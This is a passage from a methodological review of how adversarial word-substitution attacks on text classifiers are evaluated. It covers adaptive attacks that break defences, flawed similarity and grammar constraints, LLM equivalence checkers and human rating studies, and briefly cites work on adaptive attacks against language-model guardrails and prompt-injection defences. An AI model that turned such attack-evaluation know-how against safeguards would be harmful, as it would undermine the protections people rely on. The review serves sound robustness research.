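Raina and colleagues also propose a defence, which raises the temperature during training so that the model has to learn larger gaps between its scores. With rescaling in place, it raised after-attack accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point. This gain was much smaller than the illusory ones, and it varied by several points between runs.

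Hiding information can stop some attackers if they can't recover it. Rescaling requires the raw scores, which a commercial service need not reveal. Raina and colleagues also tried an attack without those scores, giving the DDi-AT model texts that had fooled the ordinary model, and its accuracy was still 52.5%. But the texts that fool the DDi-AT model still exist, and the attacks by Maheshwary and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues show that a search can work from labels alone. The 56.5% therefore reflects the failure of one search, and reporting it as robustness wrongly implies that adversarial examples are absent.

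### Testing against an informed attacker

Researchers therefore have to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. Kerckhoffs's principle in computer security similarly holds that a system should remain secure even if its design is public. Such tests are difficult to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the developers had tried to test them against adapted attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such tests. Rescaling a model's scores is thus a sensible minimum, but passing that check doesn't establish that a defence works.

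An evaluation should also limit the information available to a defence's developers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how to measure the benefit of a language model's guardrail, notes that Kerckhoffs's principle restricts what an evaluation may withhold from the attacker, then asks what it may give the defence. In text classification, for example, the shared synonym lists gave the defence information that it would not have in use.

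Studies including *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) have found that language-model defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

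## Testing the automatic checks for meaning and grammar

When an altered text passes an attack's constraints and changes the victim model's answer, researchers normally count it as the victim's error. But the constraints are automatic checks that can pass a text whose meaning has changed. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives a case from SNLI. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and an attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The victim switches its answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct. Yet TextFooler's sentence encoder gives the two versions of the second sentence a cosine similarity of 0.93, above the 0.878 that TextFooler requires, so an attack using that check would count as successful.

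Chiang and Lee looked for the source of such mistakes at every stage, from the list of candidate words to the grammar checker. They worked mainly with a public collection of adversarial examples that PWWS and TextFooler had produced from AG News items to attack BERT.

### Where the replacement words come from

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which groups English words by sense. A word with several senses belongs to several groups, and PWWS draws candidates from all of them. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and WordNet's synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS treats all three as candidates, although "I highly urge it" makes no sense in a film review.

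Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. In 4,140 successful adversarial examples, the PWWS attack had replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. (An appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same attack, which doesn't change the conclusion.) In one news item, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" where the text described a scientist analysing a politician's blood.

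Other attacks take candidates from a word embedding or from BERT, which can propose words for a position either with the original word hidden or with it in view. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each source. These are the average numbers of each kind:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Forms of the same word | Antonyms | Other words |
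|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word in view | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

On average, each source supplies fewer than one synonym with the right sense per word that TextFooler replaces. The embedding supplies the most, about one for every five replaced words.

WordNet is an imperfect standard, however, and the last column contains some good replacements. For "Sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", BERT's candidates include "announces", which isn't a synonym of "set" but would hardly change the meaning. Chiang and Lee call a WordNet synonym the minimum requirement for a valid swap. That is reasonable for an attack that claims to use synonyms, but too strict if the aim is only to keep the meaning of the text. The standard can also be too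 lenient because, as they acknowledge, a synonym with the right sense may not fit the words around it. For example, "I highly commend it" is odd in a film review. They also had no people judge the "other" words, and the program that identifies senses can make mistakes. The 0.22 is therefore a count of dictionary synonyms and a poor guide to how many candidates a reader would accept.

Even so, many of TextFooler's replacements in that news item are plainly wrong. "Private Team" became "Privy Remit", and "manned rocket" became "desolate bomb".

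### Similarity between words

A poor list of candidate words would do little harm if the next check removed the bad ones. TextFooler and GeneticAttack filter candidates by how similar their word vectors are to the original word's, which works only if good replacements score higher than bad ones.

To test this, Chiang and Lee mixed right-sense synonyms with one kind of bad replacement at a time and accepted every word whose similarity score was above a threshold. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. Plotting these two values for each threshold gives a precision-recall curve. The area under the curve is 1 if every synonym scores above every bad replacement, and about 0.5 if the mixture contains equal numbers of both and similarity is no better than guessing.

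The area can't fall to zero. In the worst case, every bad replacement scores above every synonym, so the precision at recall r is r / (1 + r), and the area is

∫₀¹ r / (1 + r) dr = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31

| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Forms of the same word | 0.433 |

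The filter is good at removing antonyms, which is what counter-fitting is for, and unrelated words. It is poor at removing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, partly because the embedding has a single vector for "recommend", whatever the word means in a given sentence.

The 0.433 is below 0.5, which means that forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tend to have higher similarity than true synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore discards synonyms while keeping changes of tense or number, most of which make the sentence ungrammatical.

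TFAdjusted uses a word threshold of 0.9. In its successful attacks on BERT, 43.2% of the replacements were other forms of the original word, compared with 5.0% for TextFooler. In one news item, "Recall Vote" in the headline became "Recall Voted", and the text warned of turmoil in the "world oil marketed".

The stricter checks did reduce the number of words from the "other" category per right-sense synonym, from about 113 in TextFooler to about ten in TFAdjusted. But the number of word forms per right-sense synonym rose from six to ten. Right-sense synonyms remained rare in both attacks, at 0.8% of TextFooler's replacements and 4.3% of TFAdjusted's. Chiang and Lee found similarly low shares when the victim was an LSTM or one of two other networks, and when TextFooler attacked film reviews.

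### Similarity between sentences

The sentence encoder is supposed to catch what the word filter misses. To test this, Chiang and Lee replaced words in a news item at one to ten of the positions TextFooler had changed, using replacements of a single kind. They measured the similarity to the original in a 15-word window, as TextFooler does.

Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Synonyms for the right and wrong senses of a word scored almost the same, and other forms of the same word scored highest. Random frequent words lowered the score further, but it stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. BERT-Attack, which compares whole texts, never requires more than 0.7. Scores were even higher on whole texts because the unchanged words make up a larger share.

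These are averages, but an attack needs a threshold that works on individual texts. The scores of individual good and bad replacements overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate them.

A better general-purpose encoder doesn't solve the problem, and an encoder's general ranking is a poor guide to its value as a constraint. Chiang and Lee repeated the test with two newer encoders, one of them the highest-ranked in a widely used software package, and saw the same pattern. Two small models did better at telling antonyms from synonyms. Both were trained on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. One of them still confused right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms, and it was marked as outdated on the website that hosts it because of its low-quality sentence vectors.

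The same caution applies to benchmark scores. Morris and colleagues note that, on STS-B, similarity scores from TextFooler's encoder correlate with human ratings at 0.782, and those from a version of BERT at 0.865. That benchmark contains many kinds of sentence pair, whereas a synonym attack produces pairs that share nearly all their words. Chiang and Lee recommend encoders that respond to small changes in wording, such as DiffCSE. Herel and colleagues trained their replacement encoder on labelled data for this purpose.

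### Grammar

LanguageTool, the grammar checker in TFAdjusted, could in principle filter out the wrong verb forms that the similarity scores let through. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it had found no errors and corrupted the verbs by a fixed rule. For example, they changed past-tense verbs to the "-ing" form and infinitives to the "-s" form. They corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. It found no errors in an item that began "IBM to hires even more new workers" and also included "the computes giant plans to has".

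The test covers only verb forms, and LanguageTool may be better at other errors. But verb forms are where TFAdjusted most needs a reliable grammar check, because a change of inflection leaves the word and sentence vectors close to the originals. LanguageTool often misses these changes too, so running all three checks together gives little extra protection against them.

### Attacking the check instead of the victim

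Chiang and Lee replaced words at random within each category, but an attack searches for whatever gets through. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* therefore aims the search at the check itself. Write F for the victim model, S for the similarity score and ε for the threshold. An attack counts an altered text x′ as a success when

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

If x′ has a different meaning, the second condition should have been false, so the error is in S. The paper calls such texts second-order adversarial examples. Its search method replaces at least three words with antonyms from WordNet and looks for combinations that stay above the threshold. A language model rejects words that are very unlikely in context.

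The paper then compares two checks, TextFooler's sentence encoder and BERTScore. At each threshold, it measures the success rate of the antonym attack on the check and of an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier. A good check lets many synonym attacks succeed before it lets many antonym texts through. The paper plots one rate against the other and divides the area under the curve by the product of each rate's highest value, which gives a score from 0 to 1. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 70% and 30%, the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

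Across nine combinations of data set and victim model, the sentence encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher every time, though by only 0.001 on MR with BERT (0.383 against 0.382). The paper calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint. This matters for Yoo and colleagues' benchmark of search methods because two of its three search spaces relied on BERTScore.

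A test in the paper's appendix complicates the ranking. It measures how well each score separates pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings, using the probability that a random same-meaning pair scores higher than a random different-meaning pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test pairs | Sentence encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
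| PAWS, where pairs share most of their words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

BERTScore does better than the encoder on the two sets that most resemble adversarial examples, but neither does well on them. The paper suggests that BERTScore may be better when one or two words change, and the encoder may be better when more words change. That would fit the main experiment, where the antonym attack had to change at least three words.

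At any threshold, ordinary successes were more than twice as common as second-order ones, and the paper infers that most adversarial examples may be genuine errors by the victim model. The comparison can't establish this, because nobody checked whether the ordinary successes had kept their meaning. Their replacements came from WordNet, which often gave PWWS synonyms in the wrong sense. The antonym attack was also harder, since some short texts don't have three words with a suitable antonym.

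Replacing words with antonyms also doesn't reliably change a text's meaning, because two antonyms can partly cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, a film that "may please those who love" loud pop songs becomes one that "may displease those who hate" them. The two statements are compatible, so the check's similarity score of 0.92 for that review is less of an error than it looks.

### Similarity scores and human ratings

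A more direct test compares an automatic score with people's ratings of the same texts. Michel and colleagues did this for the three attacks on their French–English translation system. French speakers rated how close 900 altered sentences were to the originals, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table shows how closely three automatic scores followed the ratings, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. BLEU counts shared words and phrases.

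| Attack | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Words with similar vectors | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Misspellings | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| All three together | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

chrF, which compares short runs of characters, does best in every row. A correlation of 0.59 still accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.59² ≈ 0.35). On the English translations, chrF's lead over METEOR was too small to rule out chance.

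The misspelling row weakens the same paper's finding that misspelling was the most successful of the three attacks on this language pair. That finding was based on chrF, which follows human ratings least well on misspelled text. The weak correlation may be partly due to the ratings themselves, since a correlation tends to be lower when people give most texts similar scores.

Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A minimum of 78 would therefore keep most of the good texts. But a constraint also has to exclude bad texts, and this figure doesn't measure how many of those the minimum would let through.

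### Language models as checkers

Some recent attacks use a large language model to judge whether two texts are equivalent, instead of measuring the distance between them. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) reword exam questions so that a language model answers them wrongly. They point out that changing 2p to 3p in "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" leaves the question looking very similar but changes the answer from 12 to 8. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks less similar to the original but has the same answer. Their checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, accepts a new version only if each question implies the other, nothing essential is missing, nothing has been added, and the meaning and correct answer are the same. They give it the correct answer, which makes its task easier.

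Two people then judged the same pairs of questions. The checker had accepted every pair that either person considered equivalent, but one person rejected 23% of the pairs it had accepted, and the other rejected 32%. The published figures fit a sample as small as 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31, so each percentage could be off by about 15 points.

Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00 for their attack. The same checker filters the questions during the search and calculates this error afterwards, so a result of zero is almost guaranteed. The average similarity that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler has the same weakness.

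A checker that looks fairly accurate on a fixed sample can also be much less reliable inside an attack, because the search gives it many chances to make a mistake. By the first person's judgements, the checker accepted a quarter of the pairs that weren't equivalent. Suppose an attack finds ten non-equivalent questions that fool the victim. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of accepting at least one of them.

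Checking the reworded texts with a language model after the search can show how often an encoder accepted a change in meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) studies models that answer questions from a supplied document. Its attacks reword the question until the model's answer no longer follows from the document. In one experiment, an attack replaced words in the question while a sentence encoder enforced a minimum similarity to the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then judged whether the final question was equivalent to the original. The table shows success rates before and after that judgement for two small victim models.

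| Minimum similarity | Gemma 3 1B: before | after | Llama 3.2 1B: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Even at a threshold of 0.99, far stricter than TextFooler's, the language model rejected at least three-quarters of the apparent successes. The percentages seem to be based on only 12 to 15 questions, so 20% is probably three out of 15. Sharma and colleagues conclude that 0.99 works better than 0.85, but the sample is too small to show that. The drop from "before" to "after", however, is much too large to be chance.

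The figures in the "after" columns are only as reliable as the language model's judgement. Sharma and colleagues compared its judgements with those of two people on 150 examples. They rejected 18.5% and 10.7% of the questions the model had accepted. One published example changes "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share", so the question no longer asks for the same figure.

They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

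κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The language model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. A test with two raters can hardly show more than that, because no checker can match both people on the questions where they disagree.

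## Studies in which people judge adversarial examples

Constraints such as a minimum sentence similarity substitute for human judgement, so the direct way to test an attack is to show people the texts it produces. Attack developers have often done this on a small scale, with favourable results. Independent researchers have found much lower ratings for the same attacks, partly because they chose the texts differently and asked different questions.

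### The developers' own studies

Alzantot and colleagues tested GeneticAttack by showing 20 volunteers 100 altered film reviews and asking whether each was positive or negative. The volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues describe as a small difference. But the scale's midpoint is 2.5, so the volunteers rated the texts only slightly closer to "very similar" than to "very different".

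The 92.3% is hard to interpret because the volunteers labelled no unaltered reviews, and people misread some of those too. If they would have labelled 93% of the originals correctly, the attack had almost no effect on their accuracy. If they would have labelled 99% correctly, it caused them to mislabel about one review in fifteen.

Jin and colleagues did include the original texts when they tested TextFooler. Two judges rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. Altered film reviews scored 4.01 and originals 4.22. The judges' labels for the altered and original reviews agreed 92% of the time. The judges also decided whether each altered text was similar to its original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

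### Similar words or the same meaning

Morris and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to judge whether TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserve meaning. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per attack and data set. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Both averages are well below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose.

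The table converts the ratings to a common scale, where 0 is the worst possible answer and 1 the best.

| Attack | Study | Question | Rating from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | Alzantot and colleagues | How similar are the texts? | 0.59 |
| GeneticAttack | Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 0.43 |
| TextFooler (MR) | Jin and colleagues | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar? | 0.91 |
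| TextFooler (MR) | Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 0.59 |

Morris and colleagues argue that asking people whether two texts are "similar" inflates the ratings of synonym attacks. These attacks leave most of a text unchanged, so the two versions look alike even when they make different claims. In one example from their paper, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The sentence still names the same three people and has the same structure, so a reader could reasonably call the two versions similar but could hardly agree that they mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, which runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", inflates ratings in this way.

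Their explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it. The studies also used different judges and, for TextFooler, different victim models. The highlighting may have mattered as much as the wording of the question, since Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long documents don't bother to look for a few changed words. A proper test would randomly assign the two questions to people who see the same pairs of texts.

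Workers can also misunderstand a question about meaning. In a pilot by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit into "Today was a … day". The researchers added a warning with that example and mixed in control pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance". They rejected workers who got these wrong. Morris and colleagues had no such controls and recommend them for future surveys.

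Their workers also disagreed a lot. On average, 5.09 of the ten workers judging a text chose the most common of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if they had all answered at random. The ratings of individual texts are therefore imprecise, although the average over hundreds of texts is still fairly precise.

An average can also hide many bad texts. TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, averaged 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. If two-thirds of its texts scored 4.6 and the rest scored 3, the average would be 4.07, even though a third of the texts would fall below the proposed minimum. To correct a success rate, researchers need the share of texts that pass.

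### Equally strong attacks

An attack that succeeds more often also succeeds on texts that are harder to alter well, which can lower its average rating. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, therefore adjusted six attacks so that each reduced sentiment classifiers to about the same accuracy. For short Yelp reviews, they chose accuracy levels of roughly 90%, 80% and 70%. Automatic scores showed that three of the attacks tended to produce incoherent text, so people rated only the other three, TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. HotFlip and TYC use the victim model's internals to choose replacement words.

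The raters were crowd workers who had to score at least 80% on a quiz of ten control questions and then answer another control question on every page of ten items. For each attack and accuracy level, they rated 50 altered texts, half of them originally positive and half negative. They judged whether each text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it was, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They also judged the naturalness and sentiment of 50 unaltered texts.

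TextFooler did best of the three attacks. It was the only one whose altered Yelp reviews the workers considered reasonable paraphrases, and at the 70% level they found its texts slightly more natural than the originals. But all three attacks sometimes changed the sentiment people perceived in the text, which Xu and colleagues call cheating.

These ratings are much better for TextFooler than those of Morris and colleagues. One reason may be that the attack had an easier task. At the 70% level, it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 73.6%, a success rate of only 24%, compared with its usual 93% against BERT on Yelp. The workers therefore saw the reviews on which the classifier was easiest to fool. In a later paper, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) say that they kept success rates low so that annotators could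 make sense of the texts. Keeping success rates low is a fair way to compare attacks, but it would be misleading to combine the resulting ratings with a success rate from a harsher setting.

The sample also has only 50 texts. At that size, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so TextFooler's slight lead over unaltered text could easily be due to chance.

### From single replacements to whole texts

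Hauser and colleagues had people judge one replacement at a time. For each of four attacks, workers rated 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 pairs, each within an 11-word extract. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning. Ten workers rated each pair of words without context, and five rated each extract.

| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Rated above 5 in context |
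|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The large drop for PWWS fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The original word and its replacement look like a reasonable pair out of context. BAE has the lowest ratings although it requires the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks. It uses BERT to propose words that fit the gap, but these words can still change the sentence's meaning.

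An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many whole texts would survive. They count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it reaches the threshold. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

With q = 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two changes 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. Only 11% of TextFooler's AG News examples and 26% of its Yelp examples differed from the original by one or two words. By this estimate, about 4% of TextFooler's examples and 1% of BAE's are valid, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the examples don't preserve meaning.

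The exact figure is uncertain. A share of 24% from 100 replacements has a margin of error of about eight points, and raising the share to a power magnifies the relative error. For a text with two changes, q = 0.16 gives 2.6% and q = 0.32 gives 10.2%.

The formula also assumes that one acceptable replacement doesn't make the next more likely to be acceptable, but some texts are probably easier to alter than others. If 60% of replacements were acceptable in two-fifths of the texts and none were in the rest, the overall share would still be 24%. But 14.4% of texts with two changes would be valid (0.4 × 0.6²), as would 8.6% of those with three. Any such variation makes the true share of valid texts higher than the formula's estimate. Hauser and colleagues still argue that the estimate is optimistic, because people who see several changes together may reject a text even if they would accept each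 change on its own. Ratings of whole texts could settle this, but the study has none.

Their definition is also strict, since one poor replacement invalidates a text of 80 words even if a reader would still get the main point. The control pairs included good synonyms, but the paper doesn't report how often those scored above 5, so there is no baseline for what a perfect attack could achieve. The ratings do support the more modest claim that most of TextFooler's examples probably include at least one replacement readers would reject, since readers reject about three-quarters of its replacements and its examples usually contain three or more.

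### Whether people still see the original label

The largest of these surveys covers nine word-replacement attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, 200 through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and the rest through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. The texts came from IMDB, Yelp and MR and had at most 50 words. Each participant first judged five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text in this step. They then tried to find the changed words in four more altered texts, and finally compared those four with their originals.

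In the table, FGA and IGA are revised versions of GeneticAttack, Kuleshov is an attack named after its developer, and CLARE uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words. The number of answers applies to the label and suspicion columns.

| Attack | Answers | Original label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
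| PSO | 222 | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 194 | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 101 | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 1,656 | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate on altered texts, although the researchers conclude that the attacks had changed how people understood all the altered texts that participants mislabelled.

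Participants' labels for BAE and CLARE are barely more accurate than chance. The attacks may have reversed the sentiment of some texts, or made some so vague that participants had to guess, because the survey offered only "positive" and "negative". If the remaining texts were as clear as the originals, BAE's 55.4% would mean that it had reversed 43% of the texts in the first case, or made 86% too vague to judge in the second. A "cannot tell" option, like the one Xu and colleagues offered, would distinguish the two cases.

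The paper's table of these percentages contradicts its text and may mislead readers. The text reports that five attacks differ significantly from unaltered texts and four (FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler) do not. In the table's column headed "Statistical difference with original text", however, those four have ticks and the other five have crosses. The percentages agree with the text. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that an attack is harmless. TextFooler's labels were 2.9 points less accurate than those of the originals, with a margin of error of about five points, so the real loss could be as large as eight points.

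Nearly 86% of TextFooler's texts keep their label in this survey, whereas Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% contain at least one unacceptable replacement. Both figures can be right, because a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes.

### Whether the text looks altered

Two groups have asked people to decide whether a text is genuine or altered by a computer, with similar results. Morris and colleagues mixed 100 original film reviews with versions altered by TextFooler and collected ten answers for each. People suspected 57.0% of the altered texts and 18.6% of the originals. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people suspected 61.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 21.4% of the originals.

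Morris and colleagues report that people told altered texts from originals with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This figure is the average of the 57.0% of altered texts and the 81.4% of originals that people identified correctly. Tonni and colleagues misdescribe it as the share of texts that judges rightly found suspicious. For TFAdjusted, accuracy fell to 58.8%, so its texts were harder to tell from genuine ones but still distinguishable.

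The overall suspicion rate of 60.33% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey is probably higher than it would be for typical adversarial examples. They found that suspicion rises with the share of words changed, and heavily altered texts were especially common in their sample, which they selected to cover the whole range up to 40% of words changed. The TextFooler texts that participants judged had about 27% of their words changed on average, compared with the 16.7% that Jin and colleagues report for MR. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of words, which may partly explain why FGA has the lowest suspicion rate in the table.

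Participants were much more likely to suspect an altered text when its meaning was unclear to them. They rated the clarity of each text's meaning from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear), and the average was 2.60 for altered texts and 3.44 for originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated 1, but only 25.5% of those they rated 4, hardly more than the 21.4% for unaltered texts.

People were also fairly good at finding the changed words. They identified 52.38% of these words when told how many there were. The paper doesn't report how many random guessing would find, but the number of texts at each level of alteration implies roughly a quarter.

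### A possible reversal in the grammar results

Participants who compared altered texts with their originals reported added grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts. LanguageTool, the checker in TFAdjusted, found errors in only 17.7%. Some participants may have counted odd word choices as grammatical errors, but native speakers reported added errors more often (45.0%) than people with limited English (31.7%), which suggests that many of the errors were real. Chiang and Lee had also already shown that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

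More surprisingly, Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors don't make people suspicious, and report that participants found more errors in texts they believed to be genuine. This conclusion may come from reversing the meaning of the answers to one question. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that the text has no errors. The paper's table lists suspicion rates of 44.6% for "yes", 73.0% for "no" and 63.6% for "not sure". If these are the answers to that question, people suspected texts with errors more often (73.0%) than texts without them (44.6%), as one would expect.

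Two other results in the paper are also odd. It reports the share of texts with errors for each attack, first as judged alone and then as judged beside the original. The two measures should rise and fall together, but across the nine attacks their correlation is −0.91. CLARE has the most errors by the first measure (53.8%) and the fewest by the second (16.4%), while BERT-Attack has the fewest by the first and the most by the second. The paper also reports that people noticed fewer errors as attacks changed more words, while LanguageTool found more. All three results make sense if the first measure is in fact the share of texts that respect the rules. The raw answers are public, so anyone can check this. Until someone does, the survey is poor evidence that attackers can ignore grammar.

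### Degrees of suspicion

A yes-or-no question can't distinguish mild doubt from firm conviction, so Tonni and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate texts on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The workers rated 603 original film reviews and four altered versions of each, for a total of 3,015 texts.

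| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

To compare these ratings with Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60.3%, Tonni and colleagues tried two ways of converting them to yes or no. Counting only ratings of 4 and 5 as suspicion gives 27% for altered texts, which they call "ridiculously low". Counting everything above 1 gives 71%, which they consider a closer match. Neither cut-off matches the earlier results once the original texts are included. Under the second, people would suspect 61% of originals, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. Whichever cut-off one chooses, altered texts are suspected only about ten percentage points more often than originals, whereas the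 gap in the two earlier studies was almost 40.

The attacks also rank differently across the studies. Participants in Tonni and colleagues' study found BAE's texts the most suspicious, but those in Dyrmishi and colleagues' earlier survey found them less suspicious than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues don't know why. The earlier survey selected heavily altered texts, which may have put TextFooler at a disadvantage.

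Agreement between judges was low. Three people rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same answer for only 43. Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement as the average distance of the ratings from the middle one. The result was 0.61, which they place a little under halfway between perfect agreement (0) and the worst possible disagreement (1.33). Chance is a better yardstick than the worst case. If judges ignored the text and simply picked each rating as often as people did overall, the average distance would be about 0.70. Corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, agreement is then roughly

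1 − 0.61 / 0.70 ≈ 0.13

Careless workers don't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because three native-speaking colleagues who rated 75 texts disagreed slightly more than the workers did (0.65). Genuine reviews can also sound odd. In Morris and colleagues' data, five of ten judges suspected an unaltered review that began "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

People's expectations also affect their ratings. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told people, correctly, that most of the texts were altered. The average rating of altered texts rose from 2.42 to 2.64, but the average for originals rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42. Without the originals, researchers would have attributed the increase to the attacks.

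### Predicting and reducing suspicion

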